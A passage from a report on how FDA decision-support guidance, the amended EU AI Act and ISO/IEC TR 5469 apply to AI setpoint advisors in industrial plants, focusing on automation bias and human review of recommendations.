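The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether the person receiving advice can review the reasons for it. In 2016, Congress exempted some medical decision-support software from regulation as a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. This non-binding guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier.

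Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. FDA recommends telling them which inputs the software needs, how its developers tested it, and whether data are missing or corrupted in the current case. A copilot that displayed "second thermometer unavailable" beside its recommendation would follow the same principle.

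Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion because the professional probably won't have time for an independent review. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from certain test results can fall outside FDA's active oversight, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

FDA reasons that urgency increases automation bias. The evidence is mixed, since time pressure in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment made errors larger but not more frequent. A more convincing, narrower argument is that people can't review reasons they have no time to read. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

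FDA's guidance has no legal force in a refinery. A plant copilot would also fail another of the four criteria because it analyses continuous sensor signals, and medical software that does this remains a regulated device. The time test is still useful, because a plant could compare how long an operator needs to check a recommendation with how long the advice stays valid. If checking takes ten minutes and the advice is valid for two, the plant shouldn't count the operator's approval as a review.

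The FDA considers what the software's maker intends and what information it supplies, not how often clinicians disagree with the software's recommendations. A program could meet the independent-review criterion on paper even if its users accepted everything it recommended.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU AI Act can apply directly to an advisory system in a plant, even when a person enters the setpoint. Its definition of an AI system includes software that produces recommendations capable of influencing a physical environment.

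The strictest rules a copilot is likely to face are those for high-risk systems. These systems include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Oil refineries and chemical works aren't on that list of infrastructure, but their AI can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products covered by EU safety law.

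Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when a system provides recommendations. But awareness is a modest goal, since teaching people about the bias had mixed results in the flying experiments. The article also sets no maximum for the share of wrong advice that people may accept.

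Plants don't have to meet these requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

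The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure can endanger them. The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation don't perform a safety function.

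A supplier's description of a chlorine-dosing copilot as a tool for saving chemicals therefore wouldn't settle whether it meets the definition, because a wrong recommendation could still leave people drinking under-disinfected water. The law firm DLA Piper similarly distinguishes an industrial energy optimiser, which may fall outside the definition if its failure only wastes energy, from a system that detects dangerous overheating and shuts equipment down.

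The operator may determine whether an advisory system's failure endangers anyone. A supplier might argue that a faulty recommendation is harmless because someone reviews it before acting on it. That argument is weak if operators accept 86 percent of wrong advice, and it fails if they accept all of it. No court has yet decided how the new definition applies to such a case.

Acceptance could also matter under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence decisions. A copilot whose recommendations operators almost always enter would be hard to describe that way, unless they would have chosen the same setpoints without it.

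### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

*ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024) is a technical report on AI and functional safety from two international standards bodies, written for engineers who design safety-related control systems. It applies to plants more directly than the SCHUFA ruling or FDA's guidance, but it sets no requirements for them. It sorts uses of AI into levels according to how they relate to the safety function.

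| Usage level | How AI is used | Possible example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A model that triggers a shutdown |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, but without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the shutdown system's sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Only to develop the safety system, with B1 allowing automated decisions and B2 not | A tool that helps engineers write or check shutdown logic |
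| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A copilot whose bad setpoints could make a shutdown necessary |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it can't affect it | A model that schedules office deliveries |

A setpoint copilot with a separate shutdown system most naturally belongs at level C. It isn't part of the shutdown system, but each dangerous recommendation that an operator enters places another demand on that system. The copilot's lack of write access doesn't justify level D if operators accept its advice, since bad setpoints still reach the reactor.

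Hard limits would support a claim to level D better than an approval step would. If the control system rejects any setpoint that could bring the reactor near its shutdown temperature, such a setpoint can't take effect even when the operator enters every recommendation. The plant would still have to show that the limits work when a thermometer drifts. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, a maximum setpoint of 186 °C allows a real temperature of 189 °C.
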